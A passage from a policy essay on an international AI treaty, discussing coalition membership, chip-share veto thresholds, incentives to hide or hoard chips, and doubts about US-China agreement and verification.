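Forethought considers a more aggressive option, in which the middle powers threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead of the United States unless they receive access to American frontier AI. Forethought admits that this is far outside what is politically acceptable today. Carrying out the threat would also make the race closer by helping China catch up. In the longer run, the middle powers might demand kill switches on American data centres, in case the United States stopped sharing once it had superintelligence.

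Given current capabilities, a core group of the United States, China and the main chip-producing states is much more likely to restrain anyone than a broad coalition without the two superpowers. Such a coalition could increase the penalty for racing but could not stop the race. A broad coalition will become more important as more countries become able to train dangerous systems.

### Weighting members by computing power

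A threshold could be based on members' combined share of the world's AI computing power instead of the number of member states. The next table uses the *Blueprint*'s shares and assigns the remaining 5% to all other countries together.

| Share required | A group that could meet it | Members with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | The United States alone | United States |
| 80% | The United States and the EU | United States |
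| 90% | The United States and China | United States, China |
| 96% | The United States, China, the EU and some others | United States, China, EU |

The United States could meet a two-thirds threshold, like the Montreal Protocol's, on its own, which would not reassure anyone worried about China. China would have a veto only if the threshold were above 85%, and the EU only if it were above 95%.

Naming the United States and China as required parties would have the same effect as a 90% threshold and would not depend on uncertain estimates. It would also last longer, because the other countries could meet a 90% threshold without China if China's share of chips fell to 9%. A weighted threshold is more useful for developers that nobody can name yet, because a new developer counts for more as it acquires chips.

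States could manipulate their shares of the world's chips. A state with 4% would gain a veto under a 95% threshold by increasing its stock by just over a quarter, so negotiations could set off a rush to buy chips unless the treaty used shares from an earlier date. States would also disagree about whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf should count towards the host country's share or that of the United States.

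Counting chips towards a veto would also give states a reason to keep broken ones, because MIRI's draft treats broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The draft includes this rule to stop anyone from reporting chips as scrap and using them in secret.

A state that wants to cheat has an incentive to declare fewer chips than it has, since undeclared chips escape monitoring. An agreement could counter this by using the same declaration to set a state's influence and to determine which chips are inspected. Hiding chips would then reduce the state's influence, and exaggerating its stock would oblige it to show inspectors chips it didn't have. This would not deter a state that valued a secret project more than a veto.

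### The case that a treaty is unlikely or unverifiable

Sceptics doubt that the United States and China could agree on terms even if each could verify what the other did. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared fear of catastrophe does not settle which country keeps the lead. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

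A deal could benefit both sides despite the real conflict Friedman describes. At the values Aarne and Petrie suggest, racing is worth 1.08 to a leader with an 80% chance of winning and 0.27 to the laggard, for a total of 1.35. An agreement is worth 2 in total, so any division that gives the leader between 1.08 and 1.73 leaves both better off. The difficulty is finding a division that lasts. A technological lead is harder to divide than money, and once the laggard has caught up it can demand better terms.

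Others doubt that verification would work at all. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Advocates of an AI treaty reply that frontier training is easier to detect because it needs thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make and which use a lot of electricity.

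The reply is less convincing for research than for training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview or watch. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work undetected on a new approach that needs far fewer chips.

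Monitoring what existing models do is harder than detecting the training of new ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this problem was manageable because existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much. Developers have since given their models a growing share of that research, so an agreement would now have to include monitoring of how members use their models as well as how they train them.

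Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building and to add limits as trust grows. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be a modest start. This order makes the first step easier to accept, but it delays the limits while the number of chips to find keeps growing and a dangerous training run needs fewer and fewer of them.
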